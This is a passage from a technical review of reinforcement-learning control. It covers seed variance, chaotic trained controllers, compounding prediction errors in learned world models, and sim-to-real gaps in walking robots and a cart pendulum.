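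The reward is highest just above the threshold, so training moves the bids towards the threshold, and one update that is slightly too large can move most of them below it. After that, almost every return is zero. REINFORCE multiplies each update by the return, so a batch of zero returns does not change the policy.

Kumar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each update kept the reward of REINFORCE high in every setting where they tried it. Some actor-critic runs still collapsed. Near one of these collapses, errors in the critic had reversed the ranking of winning and losing bids, so the actor was learning to make losing bids.

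An auction has no momentum or balance, and three seeds is a small sample. But a walking robot that is rewarded only for distance faces a similar sudden drop in reward if a faster gait brings it close to falling at the start of every run. The cart-pole's reward of +1 per step changes more gradually, because a pole that takes slightly longer to fall still earns more.

### Differences between random seeds

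The random seed determines the network's initial weights and the other random choices in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten HalfCheetah controllers with identical settings but different seeds. They used TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. They then divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed enough (t-test, t = −9.09, p = 0.0016) that a researcher could have presented them as results from two different algorithms.

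The p-value should be read with some caution, because successive points on a learning curve are not independent and ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had reported the same effect on HalfCheetah. It also mentioned that several published programs included code to search for the best seed.

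Henderson and colleagues also estimated 95% confidence intervals for the average return of several algorithms, using five random seeds per algorithm. DDPG is an off-policy actor-critic method and the predecessor of TD3. PPO is a simpler relative of TRPO.

| Task | DDPG | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
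| Walker2d | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) |

DDPG performed worst on the hopper and the two-legged walker, where falling over ends the episode, and best on HalfCheetah, which has no such rule. Henderson and colleagues suggest that exploration noise causes sudden failures on the less stable machines, which makes the value function hard to learn.

Other details mattered as much as the seed. Replacing PPO's policy network of two 64-unit layers with a larger one reduced its average return on the hopper from 2,790 to 61. Three published implementations of TRPO, run with the same settings, produced returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. TD3 and SAC have since largely replaced DDPG, so the individual figures are mainly of historical interest. Small samples are still common, however. For example, the 2026 auction experiments used three seeds.

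### Converged training and unstable controllers

A learning curve that levels off at a good return doesn't prove that the controller does what its designer wanted. Henderson and colleagues saw in video recordings that a policy for the simulated swimmer can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. That return looks respectable because it falls between the averages for PPO (107) and TRPO (214) on this task.

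Nor does convergence establish stability. Consider the scalar loop from the first section with c = 1.004 and no added errors, a reward of −x² per step and γ = 0.99. The true value is

−x² / (1 − γ·c²) ≈ −485·x²

A critic with the single feature x² can represent the value function exactly, and TD learning with small step sizes converges to it. Value learning succeeds by every measure, yet the plant's deviation grows more than sevenfold in 500 steps. An actor trained on this reward would at least earn a higher return by correcting more strongly, which may not be true with the cart-pole's constant reward.

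The experiments in this section measured value estimates and returns, but none tested whether small disturbances of the closed loop die out. Stabilisers such as target networks make the critic more reliable but do not guarantee that the resulting controller is stable. The SAC and TD3 controllers that Young and Pugeault found to be chaotic had been trained with these stabilisers.

### One update away from failure

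Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the controller itself in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They saved 600 policies from training runs of TD3, SAC and PPO on simulated machines. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, applied one ordinary training update to each copy using a different batch of data, and ran each updated copy for 1,000 steps. The simulator was deterministic and every run began in the same state, so any difference in return came from the update.

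For many of the policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. A failing copy usually earned rewards at almost the same rate as a successful one until it made a misstep. The two-legged walker then fell, while HalfCheetah got stuck in a position where it earned little, though it sometimes recovered.

Policies with the same average return could differ widely in how often an update broke them. In one comparison of two SAC-trained hopper policies, the fragile one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while the robust one stayed upright. A developer who chooses between saved policies by their return could easily pick a fragile one. Rahn and colleagues advise against automatically deploying the last policy from training.

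This sensitivity could come from noisy value estimates or from the closed loop between controller and environment. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) offers evidence for the loop by examining behaviour cloning, which uses no value estimates. Between successive updates, the reward the policy earned when run swung sharply, while the training loss varied by less than 1% of its range. In many pairs of policies, the one that matched the expert's actions better earned less reward. An update that hardly changes any single action can therefore change the outcome of a run, as we would expect if the loop amplifies small differences. Wang and colleagues derived their fractal objectives from the same amplification.

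Rahn and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line between fragile and robust policies from the same training run and found almost no collapse in return along the way. Between policies from different runs, the line usually crossed regions where the controller failed.

One procedure for making fragile policies more robust tests each TD3 update before accepting it. It samples many further updates from the new policy, runs each resulting policy in the simulator, and rejects the original update if the worst returns have become too low. After 40 gradient steps, failures were rarer than with ordinary TD3. The procedure needs many simulated runs for every update, so it would be impractical on a physical machine. *Moments Matter* (2026) continues this work by using the distribution of returns to stabilise policy optimisation.

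The training method also affects how much change to its weights a policy tolerates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how large random changes to the weights could be before half of 64 altered copies failed at the task. Policies trained by evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained by PPO, depending on the definition of failure. Evolution strategies test randomly altered copies of a policy and move the weights towards those that do well, so a policy that works only at one exact setting of the weights scores poorly during training. The comparison used classic control problems and small grid puzzles, which are much simpler than the walking machines in Rahn and colleagues' experiments.

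## Simulation experiments on trained controllers and learned models

Rahn and colleagues changed a policy's weights slightly and always started the machine in the same state, whereas Young and Pugeault kept trained policies fixed and changed the starting state slightly. They trained SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3, a model-based algorithm that trains its policy on short runs predicted by a learned model of the plant. They used three random seeds for each algorithm on each of seven simulated tasks: steering a point mass, balancing a cart-pole, swinging a cart-pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making the simulated cheetah run. The simulations are deterministic, so two runs of the same policy can differ only if their starting states differ.

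### How chaotic trained controllers are

To estimate the Lyapunov exponents, the program displaces the starting state by 0.0001 along each state variable in turn. The walker has 18 state variables, so it gets 18 displaced copies. The program runs all of them for 10 steps and records how much each gap has grown or shrunk. It then rescales the gaps to their original size and turns them so that they are perpendicular again. Without the rescaling, a growing gap would soon reach the limits of the machine's motion. Without the turning, every gap would line up with the fastest-growing direction, and the program could measure only the largest exponent. After 100 rounds, or 1,000 steps, each exponent is

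λ = (1/1000)·Σ ln(gap after the round / gap before the round)

where the sum runs over the rounds. A gap that grows fivefold in every round gives λ ≈ 0.16. Young and Pugeault averaged the results over 20 starting states.

SAC and TD3 were stable only on the three simple tasks, and DreamerV3 was mildly chaotic even on those. Under DreamerV3, the cart-pole kept moving within a high-reward region instead of settling at one point.

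DreamerV3's exponent on the walking task was 0.161 per step, so a gap between two runs doubles about every four steps, and a gap of 0.0001 reaches size 1 after about 57. A walker controlled by SAC was similarly sensitive. When Young and Pugeault changed its initial torso angle by 0.0005° in either direction, the runs separated clearly after about 50 steps and ended with quite different total rewards. Ordinary tilt sensors are much less accurate than that, so nobody could predict the exact path of such a robot from its measured state.

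### A penalty on separation

Young and Pugeault then changed DreamerV3's training to reduce the chaos. The algorithm's learned model is random, so it can produce several different futures from the same state under the same policy. Their version generates three futures and adds the variance between them to the quantity that training minimises:

policy loss = usual DreamerV3 loss + Σ [Var(S) + Var(H)]

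S is the predicted states, H is the model's internal memory, and the sum runs over the predicted steps. Training therefore favours actions that keep the futures close together. The table gives the total reward, out of 1,000, and the largest exponent, each averaged over three trained policies.

| Task | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty |
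|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Cart-pole balance | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker stand | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker walk | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker run | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah run | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

The exponent fell on six tasks and rose on the cart-pole swing-up, but only the point mass became stable. The improvement on the walking task is small in practice, because a gap of 0.0001 now takes about 66 steps to grow to 1 instead of 57. Rewards changed little on most tasks, and the largest loss was about 8%, on the cheetah.

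To test robustness, Young and Pugeault took policies trained without noise and added random noise to every observation on six of the tasks. The penalty clearly improved rewards on four tasks and made little difference on the standing and cheetah tasks.

The gains in robustness do not match the changes in the exponent. Standing had by far the largest reduction in chaos among these six tasks but no clear gain in reward under noise, although its noisy trajectories stayed closer together. The swing-up earned more reward under noise even though its exponent rose. The penalty may help partly because it measures disagreement between random predictions, which a policy can also lower by avoiding states where the learned model is uncertain. With only three policies per task, some of the mismatch could also be chance. Young and Pugeault note that the method may work less well where the model predicts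 the plant poorly.

### Chaos and falling

A machine can have a positive Lyapunov exponent without falling. For example, two walkers may have the same gait, but one steps slightly earlier and the timing difference keeps growing. When the difference reaches half a stride, one walker has its left leg forward and the other has its right leg forward. Their joint angles are then about as far apart as they can be, but both walkers are still upright and moving at the same speed.

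DreamerV3 had its highest exponent on the standing task, even though it performed well there, earning 973 out of 1,000. The reward is at most 1 per step, so the walker must have been standing nearly all the time. A failed machine can also have a low exponent, like the fallen pole with friction in its joint. Young and Pugeault included a controller that takes no actions and so lets the walker collapse, and this controller's largest exponent was about zero on every task.

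They also treated the sequence of rewards as a trajectory and computed an exponent for it. On the simple tasks, this exponent was negative for all three algorithms, including DreamerV3. The cart-poles DreamerV3 controlled followed unpredictable paths, but their rewards converged, so the chaos was harmless by that measure.

The reward exponent was positive on the walker and cheetah. Differences in timing could explain why rewards at a given step separate, but these differences should largely cancel in the total over 1,000 steps. The total for SAC's walker still varied widely with the size of the initial change, so some of its runs did go worse, although the average was good. Young and Pugeault report rewards but not falls, and their episodes had a fixed length, so we cannot tell from their results whether the walkers in the bad runs fell, stumbled or just moved slowly.

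Chaos undermines the usual reasoning from one test to similar cases. If neighbouring trajectories converge, one successful run is evidence about every start close to it. In a chaotic loop, that run is almost no evidence about a start that differs by a thousandth of a degree. A tester can still estimate the failure rate from many runs. For example, 300 independent runs without a fall suggest a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That estimate holds only for the test conditions, and it doesn't identify which starts lead to failure.

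A negative exponent describes only the response to a displacement of 0.0001, so a controller can correct every tiny disturbance and still fall after a moderate push.

### Prediction errors in a learned model

When nearby trajectories separate, this also limits how far ahead a learned model can predict, because an error in one predicted state acts like a small change in the starting state for the rest of the run.

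The error-growth formula for the scalar loop applies here with the model's Lipschitz constant L in place of c. L is the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states when the action is the same, and ε is the largest one-step error on real states. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes small errors as accumulating multiplicatively, but the formula implies exponential growth only when L is above 1.

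Even then the formula is a worst case, since it assumes the largest growth at every step. Better training also cannot reduce L without limit. If the plant itself multiplies deviations by 1.1, an accurate model must do the same.

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested which factors most affect compounding prediction errors. Their main plant was linear, with three state variables and an adjustable eigenvalue ρ, the factor by which a deviation eventually grows or shrinks at each step. They trained models on 100 runs with random actions and measured the prediction errors on 100 others.

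The plant's own dynamics had the strongest effect. For clearly stable plants, the error rose over a short horizon and then levelled off. It became much larger as ρ approached 1, and for unstable plants it grew too quickly to plot. More noise in the plant made predictions less accurate overall but did not make them diverge faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on how fast the error grew if the coupling strength between them stayed bounded. Changing the network's size and training made little difference on this plant.

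In the linear experiment, Lambert and colleagues chose the effect of the input at random for each run, so no model could have learned it. Removing the input reduced the error about a hundredfold. Much of the original error was therefore unavoidable, which may have hidden differences between good and bad models. The choice of model mattered more on simulated robots and on recordings from a real four-rotor drone and a real four-legged robot, but no type was best in every case.

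In most cases, the predictions were already useless for control when their errors levelled off. On the linear plant, a model that always predicted zero had errors comparable to a neural network's, even though its predictions cannot help a controller choose between actions.

### Policies that react to the predicted state

Lambert and colleagues gave their models a fixed sequence of actions. A policy chooses each action from the current state, and in a rollout, where the model's predictions supply its own next inputs, it can choose from the predicted state. In *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) call rollouts with fixed actions blind and those with actions chosen from predicted states informed.

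A learned model's prediction error can depend on whether the model is given recorded actions or the policy chooses each action from the predicted state. Suppose the plant is x ← 1.1·x + u, the learned model is x ← 1.12·x + u, and the policy is u = −0.2·x. Starting from x = 1, the real state is about 0.005 after 50 steps. If the model is given the 50 actions that the policy took on the real plant, its prediction is off by about 26. If the policy chooses each action from the predicted state instead, the prediction is off by only about 0.01, because the state is multiplied by 0.92 at each step in the model and by 0.9 in the real plant, so both approach zero.

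Wissmann and colleagues found the same pattern on the cart-pole. They trained small networks on 20,000 steps from a random policy, which dropped the pole after 22 steps on average. In blind rollouts, even the best model diverged from the true trajectory well before a few hundred steps. In informed rollouts, every model stayed close except one trained for one pass over the data.

They then estimated the value of a policy by adding up predicted rewards over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99. The typical error was 3.9, where no value can exceed 100. Fitted Q evaluation, a model-free method that bootstraps, had an error of 26.1 on the same data. A network of the same size had an error of only 6.4 when they trained it on the rollout values, so network size did not cause the larger error. They also replaced the bootstrapped targets in a Q-learning method with rollout estimates. The share of training iterations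 that produced a policy able to balance the pole for 5,000 steps in every test run rose from 3.8% to 23.3%.

Long rollouts can therefore be accurate, but this result depends on a policy that stabilises both the plant and the model. Such a policy also keeps the cart-pole near the centre, where the random data were plentiful. On a walker with a chaotic closed loop, the predicted and real trajectories would separate even if the policy reacted to every predicted state. The predicted average reward could still be about right, but the cart-pole experiment cannot establish that.

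Training adds another difficulty, because it changes the policy to earn more reward in the model. If the model overestimates the reward for some states or actions, training moves the policy toward them.

### Short rollouts, ensembles and multi-step models

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies for compounding prediction errors and concludes that none of them eliminates the problem. The simplest is to start many short rollouts from recorded states, so the model's errors have only a few steps to grow.

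Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022), in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, measured how errors in a learned model affect training. Their version of SAC adds up predicted rewards over H steps and uses the critic's estimate for the rest, so with a larger H it relies less on the critic and more on the model. They trained it on five simulated machines with H from 1 to 30, once with a learned model and once with the true simulator.

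With the learned model, rollouts longer than about 3 to 5 steps mostly slowed learning, and the method could not solve HalfCheetah with 30-step rollouts (H = 30). With the true simulator, longer rollouts helped, but most of the benefit came by H = 5 or 10. Short rollouts therefore lose little of the benefit in this method, but the critic still has to estimate the return after the rollout ends, so bootstrapping errors remain.

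Changing where short rollouts start can make them more useful. *WoVR* (2026) trains policies that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. In long rollouts from the beginning of a task, its learned model sometimes predicted success where the real attempt had failed, and training would have rewarded the policy for these false successes. *WoVR* therefore starts some rollouts near critical moments, especially states where the current policy fails. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), however, longer rollouts produced better policies within the range tested, possibly because more of them reached the end of the task and earned its reward.

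An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data. If they disagree about the next state, the prediction is probably unreliable, and the program can subtract a penalty from the reward at that step. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested how well disagreement indicates error in a published five-predictor model of a four-legged robot. At 100 steps, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so it was good at distinguishing better predictions from worse ones. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

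Singh found that the disagreement was too small by a factor that rose from 6.6 one step ahead to 31 at 100 steps, so no single penalty weight can correct it over the whole rollout. The disagreement is too small partly because the five predictors share most of their network and are therefore likely to make the same mistakes.

Multi-step models avoid feeding predictions back in as inputs. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with a separate function for each horizon h, trained to predict the state after h actions directly from the real starting state. The paper's bound on the value error counts each prediction error once, while the corresponding bound for a one-step model counts each error again for every later step it affects. If every error has size e and the rollout has 8 steps, the errors total 7e for the multi-step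 model and 28e for the one-step model.

That advantage shrinks if direct predictions get worse as h increases. They must get worse on a chaotic plant, because the state after h steps becomes more sensitive to the starting state as h grows. Asadi and colleagues used horizons of up to 8 steps on the cart-pole, the acrobot and a simulated lunar lander. Averaged over 100 runs, learning with the multi-step model matched or beat learning with a one-step model.

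An alternative that needs less computation keeps a single one-step network but trains it on rollouts of its own predictions, so that it learns from the kind of inputs it will receive in use. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, combine this training with a compressed representation of a quadrotor's state and argue that this avoids the error growth of ordinary predictors. However, their model still feeds each predicted representation into the next step, so the same formula applies, with L measured in the compressed space.

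### Training a walking robot inside a learned model

The model that Singh audited uses this kind of training. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) trained a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to simulate the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The network receives the last 32 measurements and actions and predicts the next 8 steps, feeding each prediction back in as input. The paper then trained a walking policy with PPO on rollouts of 100 steps, or 2 seconds.

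The policy tracked its speed commands as well as one trained in a conventional physics simulator, and both earned a reward of 0.90. The learned model used 6 million recorded simulator steps, while the conventional training used 250 million. Early in training, the predicted reward was higher than the true reward because the policy exploited errors in the model, but the two later converged. Li and colleagues had less success when they trained the model and policy together from scratch, because the policy could then exploit the model's errors more easily.

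Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the model and compared this training with ordinary one-step training on ten recorded episodes, holding out each episode in turn. The one-step-trained model had about 10% less error than the other model when predicting one step ahead, but twice as much at 100 steps and five times as much at 368 steps.

The model's Lyapunov exponent helps explain the reversal. It was +0.61 per second for models trained one step ahead, −0.43 for those trained on 8-step rollouts and −1.38 for those trained on 32-step rollouts. Over 2 seconds, a small error would grow about 3.4-fold in the one-step models and shrink by more than half in the 8-step models. But a model can damp small errors and still settle on the wrong motion. Of 17 models that predicted worse at 100 steps than the assumption that nothing changes, 15 had an exponent of zero or below.

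Singh also trained policies inside the models and tested them in a separate physics simulation. In a pilot, the policies from three rebuilt models fell in every test run, but their predicted returns were higher than those from the original model, whose policy fell in 10% of runs. The rebuilt models had learned from recordings that contained no falls, so at most 0.2% of their predicted runs ended in a fall.

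Better predictions did not reliably produce better walking either. Singh gave 18 copies of the original model a little extra training on data from the new physics simulation. All 18 then predicted that simulation better at one and eight steps ahead, but only 2 did at 100 steps. Policies trained in 13 of the 18 failed to walk properly. Singh also took a policy already known to walk and ran it inside each model. How well it walked there seemed to be a better guide than prediction error to how well policies trained in that model would walk. This was a secondary result, however, and the main statistical tests of which check works best were inconclusive.

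The audit covered one robot with one gait on flat ground, using a laptop and a small training budget. Even the policies from the original model fell far more often than the policy Li and colleagues released. The failures of the rebuilt models may therefore be due to limited data and training as much as to a fault in the method.

A learned model can also make errors that do not come from compounding. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) found that the motion in a model's 64-step rollouts showed no detectable dependence on friction, even when the training data covered the full range of friction in the test. Shorter rollouts would not correct this error, and a policy trained on such predictions would get no training signal to walk differently on a slippery floor.

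## Tests on physical machines and records from machines in use

Most learned robot controllers train in a conventional simulator, which computes the machine's motion from the equations of physics. These equations omit some physical effects, and some of their parameters may be wrong. Roboticists call the difference between the simulated and the physical machine the sim-to-real gap. Because of this gap, the closed loop can have a different growth factor on the physical machine than in the simulator, so deviations that shrink in training may grow on the machine.

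### What simulators get wrong

*Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the main sources of the gap between simulation and the physical robot as sensor noise, modelling errors, and differences in how promptly and accurately the motors carry out commands. The scalar plant x ← 1.1·x + u is enough to show how each can disturb a control loop.

With the controller u = −0.7·x, close to the best gain in the LQR example, the loop multiplies a deviation by 0.4 at each step. If the controller acts on a measurement that is one step old, the loop is stable for gains between 0.1 and 1. With a delay of two steps, the upper limit falls to 0.59, so at a gain of 0.7 the deviation swings from side to side and grows by about 5% per step. Walking policies often issue 50 commands per second, which makes two steps 40 milliseconds.

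Motor limits shrink the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its target. If the motor can exert at most 1 unit of force, no controller can recover from a deviation above 10, because the plant then adds more than 1 unit per step. A simulator that allows 1.2 units raises this limit to 12, so a controller could recover from a deviation of 11 in every simulated run even though it could never do so on the machine.

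Suppose next that friction in the gearbox absorbs the first 0.1 units of every command. A gain of 0.2, which would bring the deviation to zero without friction, now lets small deviations grow until they settle at 1. Raising the gain to 0.7 reduces the remaining deviation to 0.17.

The controller multiplies sensor noise by its gain. If each measurement is off by at most ν, the deviation stays within about 1.2ν at a gain of 0.7 but can reach 9.5ν at a gain of 1.9, although the loop is stable at both gains. A higher gain therefore helps against friction, but makes the loop more sensitive to delay and can amplify noise.

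### A pendulum that balanced only in simulation

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained two small neural networks with REINFORCE to control a real pendulum on a motor-driven cart. The reward was +1 for each 0.01-second step in which the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians (11.5°) of upright.

One controller trained on a detailed model of the laboratory machine. The other trained on a simplified linear model that left out friction and the motor's inertia and treated the pendulum's weight as concentrated at a point. With Xu and Tran's parameter values, friction provides about 41% of the cart's resistance to motion and the motor's electrical braking provides the rest, so the cart in the simplified model moved much too freely.

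Both controllers balanced the pendulum in simulation. The controller trained on the linear model also balanced it on the detailed model, where its trajectories looked much the same as on the linear one. The only sign of trouble was that the cart moved slightly beyond the 0.2-metre limit.

Xu and Tran recorded five runs with each controller on the physical machine. With the controller from the linear model, the pendulum fell within about 5 seconds in one run. The cart ran off the track after about 4 seconds in another and after almost 30 seconds in a third. In the other two runs the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. Nobody touched the pendulum in any of these runs.

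The controller trained with the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14°, more than the angle that ended an episode in training. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from anticlockwise ones, so the network had not learned the task's symmetry.

To look for the cause, Xu and Tran calculated how strongly each of the model's 12 parameters affected the simulated closed loops. Cart friction ranked fifth with the controller from the linear model and ninth with the other controller. They conclude that the missing friction may be one of the main reasons for the failure. But they did not train a controller on a model that lacked only friction, so the other simplifications may also have contributed.

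In simulations on the detailed model from 80,979 starting states, the controller from the linear model succeeded from about 20% of them and the other controller from 57%. These percentages do not measure the size of each region of attraction, because the search concentrated on states near earlier successes. Still, a controller with a small region of attraction can look perfect in a few runs that start near upright.

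The experiment compared only one trained controller per model, a common weakness in this field. Henderson and colleagues found large differences between controllers that differed only in their random seed, so part of the contrast could be due to luck in training. Settling this would take several controllers from each model, rather than more runs with the same two.

### How accurate a simulator has to be

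In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), notes from his graduate course on feedback and learning, Recht argues that nobody knows how accurate a simulator must be. Engineers expect a simple model to work if the controller can act quickly and forcefully enough, but they can't say how quickly or forcefully it must act. Adding detail doesn't always help. Recht mentions a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple and inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more accurate one.

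On the other hand, two plants that behave almost identically on their own can behave completely differently under feedback control. As Recht puts it, "Your model needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", and engineers usually cannot know those places beforehand. On the pendulum, cart friction may have been one of them. Hinge friction and motor inertia had little effect with either controller, so leaving them out of the model was probably harmless.

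Measurements on a physical machine can fail to show whether a new controller will be stable. An expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on, to protect itself and people nearby, so its data come from a closed loop. Suppose that the plant is x ← a·x + b·u and the controller in use is u = −0.2·x. The loop multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step both when a = 1.1 and b = 1 and when a = 1.3 and b = 2. No amount of data from this loop can distinguish the two plants, but a new controller, u = −1.2·x, would stabilise the first and make the second diverge.

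If engineers can add a known test signal to the motor commands, they can tell the two plants apart, because the plants respond to it with different strengths. In that case, Recht's conclusion that the parameters in a simulator remain guesses is too pessimistic. But the signal has to be strong enough to stand out from the noise and gentle enough not to knock the robot over. The same difficulty appeared in the proofs about learning to stabilise an unknown plant.

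### Training on many simulated machines

Domain randomisation allows for uncertainty in the parameters by drawing friction, masses, delays and other quantities at random from chosen ranges at the start of each simulated run. The policy has to work on all the resulting machines, and designers hope that the physical one behaves like some of them.

Recent projects choose these ranges differently. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), Poddar, McCrory and colleagues randomised almost everything when they trained a Unitree H1-2, a full-sized humanoid, to stand up after falls. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), Zeng and Dixit varied mainly the joints and sensors of a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025),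 Miller, Yu and colleagues measured or fitted the motor properties of Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, and kept them fixed. Liao and colleagues built their own small humanoid and measured its parts, which let them use narrow ranges.

| Robot | Ground friction coefficient in training | Command delay in training | Motors and joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1-2 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 10 to 40 ms, random per run | Stiffness and damping varied by ±25% |
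| Unitree Go2 | No range listed | No range listed | Stiffness 22 to 27, damping 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Spot | 0.3 to 1.0 | 5 ms, fixed | Friction and motor limits fitted to the robot |
| Berkeley Humanoid | 0.2 to 1.25 | None, because the hardware delay is at most 2 ms | Narrow ranges from measurements |

Wide randomisation ranges can make a controller slower to correct deviations. If the scalar plant's input may be half or twice as strong as expected, and the delay may be up to two steps, a single gain has to lie between 0.2 and about 0.3 to stabilise every version of the plant. At a gain of 0.25, the expected plant without delay loses only 15% of its deviation per step, compared with 60% at a gain of 0.7. Liao and colleagues avoided randomising general quantities such as "motor strength" for this reason. They regard it as a lazy way to cover uncertainty about the motors, and it can make policies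 needlessly cautious.

Randomisation also does not guarantee that the policy works throughout the chosen ranges, because training usually maximises the average return. If 1% of the simulated robots fall immediately, the average drops by only about 1%. Recht adds that nobody knows the right distribution to sample from. It is unclear what drawing a floor's friction at random would mean, since a robot in a greasy kitchen meets the same slippery floor all day.

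Testing one uncertainty at a time can also be misleading, a point that Recht takes from robust control, the branch of control theory that designs for the worst case. A gain of 0.5 stabilises the scalar plant with either a delay of two steps or a motor 30% stronger than expected. With both changes, the effective gain is 0.65, above the limit of 0.59, and the loop diverges. Domain randomisation samples combinations, but it may rarely sample the worst ones when many parameters vary independently. If a failure occurs only when each of five parameters is in the worst tenth of its range, only one run in 100,000 will include it.

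A program can search for difficult parameters and train the controller on them more often, which makes training more like robust control. Recht notes that people dislike robust control because it produces conservative controllers, so this method has the same drawback as training on wide ranges of parameters.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Miller and colleagues instead tried to make one simulator more accurate. They timed how long Spot took to confirm motor commands and delayed commands in the simulator by 5 milliseconds. They estimated sensor noise from recordings of a slow walk. Joint friction and the motors' limits on torque and speed were harder to measure, so they modelled these with eight parameters and searched for the values that best reproduced the robot's behaviour.

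Miller and colleagues ran four sequences of walking and running commands on the robot, five times each, and recorded all the joint positions, joint speeds and policy actions. They then measured how far the distribution of these values in simulation was from the distribution on the robot. They did not compare the runs step by step because small differences compound until even an accurate simulator no longer matches the recording, as happens with two runs of the chaotic walkers that Young and Pugeault simulated.

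One of their two measures was the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in values needed to turn one distribution into the other. If every simulated knee angle is 0.1 radians too large, the distance is 0.1 radians, even if the simulated steps fall at different moments from the real ones. Because the measure ignores the order in which the values occur, it may not detect some timing errors.

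Miller and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that tried ten sets of parameters in each of 100 rounds, then trained a new policy with the best set. On the robot, the new policy reached 5.2 metres per second, compared with a sustained speed of about 3.7 for the old one, in a gait where all four feet are sometimes off the ground. The robot also stayed upright on soapy plexiglass, including once when a knee hit the ground.

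This is good evidence that a learned controller can work on hardware at the limits of its motors, which one might have expected to be the hardest case for a policy trained in simulation. Only a simple position controller sits between the policy and the joints. The comparison with the old policy is also fairly clean, because the only changes were new simulator parameters and small adjustments to the reward. The comparison with Spot's standard controller is weaker evidence for the merits of learning, because its top speed of 1.6 metres per second is a limit on a product for customers.

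Even after the fit, the simulated legs swung forward faster than the real ones because the simulator did not include the limits of the robot's power supply. Miller and colleagues show what the policy can do but do not report how often the robot fell, so we can learn little about reliability from the speed record.

Liao and colleagues designed their robot to be easy to simulate. It has no springs, nearly all the motors sit directly at the joints, and a fast internal network keeps the delay between 0.5 and 2 milliseconds. This method is of little use for a robot bought ready-made. Over 60 seconds of changing commands, the average error in forward speed was 0.051 metres per second in simulation and 0.058 on the robot. For sideways speed, the errors were 0.086 and 0.116. The policy had no memory with which to adapt to the robot, so these results suggest that the gap between simulation and the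 robot is small, at least for ordinary walking.

### Trials on walking robots

Zeng and Dixit tested policies whose training gives more weight to bad outcomes. Ordinary PPO maximises the average return. Their version also requires the average return over the worst fraction α of runs (the worst 5% for α = 0.05) to stay above a threshold, which rises as the policy improves.

The policies were trained on flat simulated ground, and three of them were tested on the Go2 robot. The robot walked on a flat floor, over a ramp, and on artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath, where it had to stay on its feet and follow commands for 80 seconds. The table gives the share of successful runs.

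| Setting | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | Ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden cones | 85% | 60% | 55% |

Zeng and Dixit report 15 runs for each policy and setting, but most of these percentages do not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 15. If 15 is right, the 40-point difference between the best policy and PPO on the ramp has a margin of error of about 33 points. The benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

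The policies' results did not differ on the flat floor, and on the ramp they failed for different reasons. PPO lost its balance after unexpected contacts. The policy with α = 0.25 mostly drifted off the side, and the one with α = 0.05 was often too cautious to climb. Only PPO's loss of balance is clearly a failure of stability, so a success rate is a poor measure of how often the closed loop diverges.

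PPO had the highest return on a simulated slope of 20° but the lowest success rate on the real ramp. The real ramp also involved unexpected contacts, which may have mattered more than the slope.

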